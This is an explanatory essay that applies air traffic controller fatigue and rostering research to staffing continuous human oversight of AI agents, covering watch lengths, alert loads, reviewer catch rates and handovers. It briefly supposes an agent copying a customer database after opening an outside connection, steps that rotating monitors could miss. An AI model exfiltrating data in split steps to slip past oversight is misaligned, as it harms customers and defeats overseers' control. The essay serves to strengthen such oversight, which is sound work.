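Most US air traffic controllers cover single night shifts with a schedule that leaves very little time for sleep. Known as the 2-2-1 or "rattler", it usually has two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and one midnight shift, each starting earlier in the day than the one before. Controllers fit five shifts into about four days and then have some 80 hours off, but they work the last day shift and the midnight shift within 24 hours. In January 2024, 69% of midnight shifts began on the same day that the controller had finished a day shift.

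In a large FAA survey from 1999 and 2000, air traffic controllers reported sleeping about 8 hours before an afternoon shift and 3.5 hours before a midnight shift. A 2012 NASA study found 3.25 hours of sleep before a midnight shift, and sleep logs from 95 volunteers in Miami showed 2.4 hours.

In the FAA survey, 36% of respondents said they had fallen asleep at the wheel while commuting for midnight shifts. The scientists who reviewed the schedule also warn that long-term shift work damages health.

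The evidence on accuracy is weaker. In the NASA study, 18% of controllers reported an operational event, such as an error, in the past year, and 56% of those thought fatigue had contributed. These are the controllers' own explanations, and the study had no comparison group on a better schedule. Some FAA experiments found that controllers performed no worse on the 2-2-1 schedule than on alternatives. The scientists reply that the alternatives, such as five night shifts in a row, were tiring too. The schedule clearly deprives people of sleep, but nobody has measured how many mistakes a better one would prevent.

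European air traffic controllers mostly follow rosters in which each shift is later than the last, but EASA still found that working at night raised the risk of critical fatigue by 253%. Each extra day of rest after a night shift cut the risk by 43%. In a separate study of aircrew, EASA found that fixed limits alone were not enough to prevent high fatigue on night flights.

Shift length matters partly because it affects how long someone has been awake. The US ten-hour limit for air traffic controllers covers only time spent controlling traffic, so training and office work can make the day longer. One controller's records from January 2024 show a 15.2-hour shift, about four hours off, and then another shift of more than six hours. An AI company that limits only the hours spent monitoring AI could put someone on a night watch after an afternoon of meetings.

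Employers also break their own rules. In the first ten weeks of 2024, US air traffic controllers began 442 shifts after less than eight hours off. One controller worked all 70 days, nearly always at night. The scientists caution that these records need checking, but they show why a company should compare the hours people worked with the published rota.

### When staffing runs short

In July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed with the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), a union, to give controllers 10 hours off between shifts and 12 hours off before and after a midnight shift. They also set up a group to look for ways to eliminate the 2-2-1 schedule, according to NATCA's *Fatigue MOU* (2024).

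A year later, the FAA's *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025) suspended the agreed 12 hours off before a midnight shift until 31 December 2026, but kept the 12 hours off afterwards. According to NATCA's *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update* (2025), facilities did not have enough staff to follow the rule. The FAA and NATCA also postponed their review of the 2-2-1 schedule until they planned the 2027 rotas. During 2026, a controller could still finish a day shift at 12:30 p.m., try to sleep in the afternoon, and start a midnight shift at 10:30 p.m.

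The FAA's rules on naps for controllers have loosened. Its operating order used to forbid sleep during any period of assigned duty, which may have discouraged controllers from sleeping even on breaks. The 2024 agreement allowed naps on authorised breaks during midnight shifts. The FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026), in force since August, tells supervisors not to allow sleep in the areas where controllers direct aircraft. It mentions a plan for a minimum break length but doesn't specify a length.

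A nap or scheduled break also requires enough people on duty for someone else to take over. The scientists describe how controllers on a midnight shift sometimes informally arrange long breaks for each other. If one calls in sick, the other may get little or no rest.

### Staffing one post around the clock

Suppose a company wants one person watching its AI agents at all times, which is 168 hours a week. Each shift has seven usable hours. Overseers spend 40 minutes of each hour on watch and 20 off it, a pattern chosen for illustration rather than taken from an experiment. Each person averages 4.25 shifts a week, which is five shifts less 15% for holidays, illness and training.

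Hours on watch per shift = 7 × 40/60 = 4.67

Shifts per week = 168 / 4.67 = 36

People = 36 / 4.25 ≈ 8.5

Without the 20-minute periods off watch, the company would need 168 / 7 = 24 shifts a week and about 5.6 people. Those periods therefore add 12 shifts, or 84 paid hours, a week and increase the team by half.

These figures assume that the company can use everyone's time efficiently, which is hard with a single post. When one overseer takes a 20-minute break, someone else has to step in and is then idle for the next 40 minutes. With two posts, three people can rotate so that each watches for 40 minutes and rests for 20.

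| Minutes past the hour | On watch | Off watch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | Ana and Ben | Chloe |
| 20 to 40 | Ben and Chloe | Ana |
| 40 to 60 | Chloe and Ana | Ben |

Each person watches for 40 minutes at a stretch. The two watchers change one at a time, so someone in the room has always seen what happened in the last 20 minutes. A company with one post might instead keep two people on duty throughout, each watching half the time. That would take 48 shifts and about 11 people, unless the second person had other work that was easy to leave.

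The result also depends on the other assumptions.

| Pattern for one post | Shifts per week | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken watching | 24 | 5.6 |
| 50 minutes on watch per hour | 28.8 | 6.8 |
| Two hours on, then 30 minutes off, as for UK controllers | 30 | 7.1 |
| 40 minutes on watch per hour | 36 | 8.5 |
| 40 minutes per hour, with 3 of them spent on handover | 38.9 | 9.2 |
| 30 minutes on watch per hour | 48 | 11.3 |

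Air traffic control provides a check on these numbers. US controllers spent an average of 4.01 hours at their positions per eight-hour shift in 2025, according to the FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*. At that rate, the monitoring post would need about 42 shifts and 9.9 people. The FAA wants to raise the average above five hours with better scheduling software, which it says could meet its staffing targets. It also says the software should account for fatigue, but some of the apparently unused time may be the long breaks that help controllers stay alert at night.

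Absences may also be higher than 15%. The FAA now plans for 1.87 controllers for each one it needs on duty every day, so each works about 3.7 shifts a week. At that ratio, the 40-minute pattern would need 9.6 people instead of 8.5.

A company that hires only enough people for an average week will also be short-staffed in some weeks. Suppose it needs to fill 36 shifts a week and hires nine people, each working up to five. With one person away, the other eight can fill 40 shifts, but with two away, the other seven can fill only 35. If each person independently missed 15% of weeks, two or more would be away in about 40% of weeks. Hiring a tenth person would cut the share of weeks with a shortage to about 18%. Planned holidays are easier to spread out than illness, so the real shares should be lower. Without spare capacity, though, the company will end up relying on overtime or cancelling breaks.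 By 2025, overtime among US air traffic controllers was about three times its 2008 rate.

The rota also has to cover nights. If a third of the 36 shifts fall at night, each of the 8.5 people works about 1.4 night shifts a week. Under the UK limit, that could mean two nights in a row about every ten days, followed by at least 54 hours off. A company with offices in time zones eight hours apart could avoid most night work by passing the post from one office to the next, but teams that rarely meet would then have to hand over to each other.

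### Pace, alerts and time off watch

The calculation counts every hour of watching equally, although the number of alerts may matter more than the time. If each alert takes a minute to assess and 30 arrive per hour, an overseer is busy for half of the watch. At 60 per hour, the overseer has no slack, and any burst creates a backlog. A second post would fix that but double the team to about 17 people. A better filter that removed half of the alerts without losing real problems would save the work of eight or nine people.

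Since baggage screeners missed more when they worked long and fast, a company could end each watch after 40 minutes or a set number of alerts, whichever came first. But an overseer who gets only two alerts a night may struggle to stay awake. The scientists who advised the FAA warn that automation can leave people with so little to do that hidden sleepiness overcomes them. In that case, short watches, naps and the company of others are more useful than a lower workload.

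The company also has to decide what people do during the 84 hours a week they spend off watch. Overseers could write up incidents or practise the underlying work without AI. Reading another agent's transcripts would probably tire the same kind of attention they use on watch. If half of the 84 hours went to useful work of a different kind, the pattern would take up a net 42 hours of staff time, or six shifts. The other half should remain rest, especially at night.

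To choose how long people stay on watch, the company could randomly assign each week a watch length of 30, 40 or 60 minutes, then compare catches and false alarms on seeded tests. It should also ask people how tired they are, because a schedule can exhaust them before it affects their results.

### What extra staff can't fix

Testing overseers with planted problems early in a watch shows the most that breaks could improve detection. If overseers catch 95% of problems in the first ten minutes and 80% after an hour, shorter watches could recover up to 15 problems in every 100, which may well justify adding three people.

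Anthropic's testers caught so few dangerous commands even early in a session that breaks could have helped them catch only three or four more in every 100. Increasing the team by half for that gain would be poor value. Approving commands is also a different task from watching a live system, so a company should measure its own catch rates early and late in a session before it hires anyone.

Adding a second reviewer helps more, but not enough. If two people each catch 13.6% of problems, the testers' overall rate, and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one catches a problem is:

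1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 0.25

Together they catch about 25% of problems. Catching 90% would take 16 such reviewers. Staffing 16 posts around the clock on the 40-minute pattern would take about 136 people, and each false alarm from any of them would delay harmless work. The true catch rate would probably be lower, because reviewers who see the same unclear prompt tend to miss the same things.

If even well-rested people miss most problems, the company should change the task. When the prompt doesn't show what a command will do, clarifying it will help more than giving the reader more rest. If harm follows within a second or two, as in the Tempe crash, an automatic stop is safer than relying on someone's reactions. If a rule can identify most dangerous actions, software can apply it to every action at any hour. People can then focus on unusual cases that require context and judgment.

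Automation can also change the job from watching to being on call. Under the UK limits, an air traffic controller can be on call for up to 20 hours at a time, and no more than twice in six days. Hours spent at the workplace count double. Four people could therefore take turns so that one is always on call, before allowing for holidays and call-outs.

That is less than half the team needed for continuous watching, and people can sleep between calls. But someone who has just woken up may need minutes to understand the situation, so the system must be able to pause safely until then. The person on call also sees only what the software flags, so the company would still have to review a random sample of unflagged actions during the day to find what it misses.

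### Lost context and wider exposure

Rotation can also make it harder to connect an AI agent's actions. Changing overseers every 40 minutes means 252 handovers a week, compared with 24 when people watch for seven hours. A six-hour task by an agent would span nine watches. The overseer who sees the agent copy a customer database may not know that a colleague saw it open a connection to an outside server two hours earlier, and each step might look harmless alone.

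A company can reduce this loss by changing overseers when an agent finishes a stage of its work, even if one watch lasts 35 minutes and the next lasts 45. The outgoing overseer could name anything unresolved, and the incoming one could repeat it back, as pilots do with instructions from air traffic controllers. A running log would help overseers see patterns that span several watches.

Air traffic control has some protections of this kind. During the first 90 minutes of a US midnight shift, two controllers are not allowed to merge their positions and leave one person in charge. The rule appears to give both of them time to learn the situation before either takes a break. The UK allows up to 15 minutes for an orderly handover before a shift, without counting it towards the incoming controller's hours.

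By contrast, US facilities can suspend the electronic acknowledgment of aircraft handoffs between controllers when one person is working alone at night. The scientists object that this removes a check when people are most likely to make mistakes. A company short of staff at 4 a.m. would also be tempted to skip the handover.

People also get less practice. On the 40-minute pattern, each overseer watches for about 20 hours a week instead of 30, so new staff take longer to see the same number of unusual cases. For some tasks, one person who follows an agent's work from start to finish, with breaks while the agent pauses, may do better than a team that rotates.

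Rotation spreads distressing material across more people. Suppose a tenth of the watching, or 16.8 hours a week, involves abusive or violent content. With unbroken watching, 5.6 people would each see about three hours of it a week. With the 40-minute pattern, each person would see about two hours, but the number of people exposed would rise by about half, to 8.5.

Whether rotation helps depends on how harm rises with exposure. If every hour does the same harm, rotation spreads the harm among more people without reducing the total. If harm begins only above a certain amount of exposure, rotation could keep everyone below it. If daily exposure is especially harmful, as the surveys of content moderators suggest, the company could keep the 40-minute watches but send distressing material to a few volunteers on set days, who could stop without losing pay.
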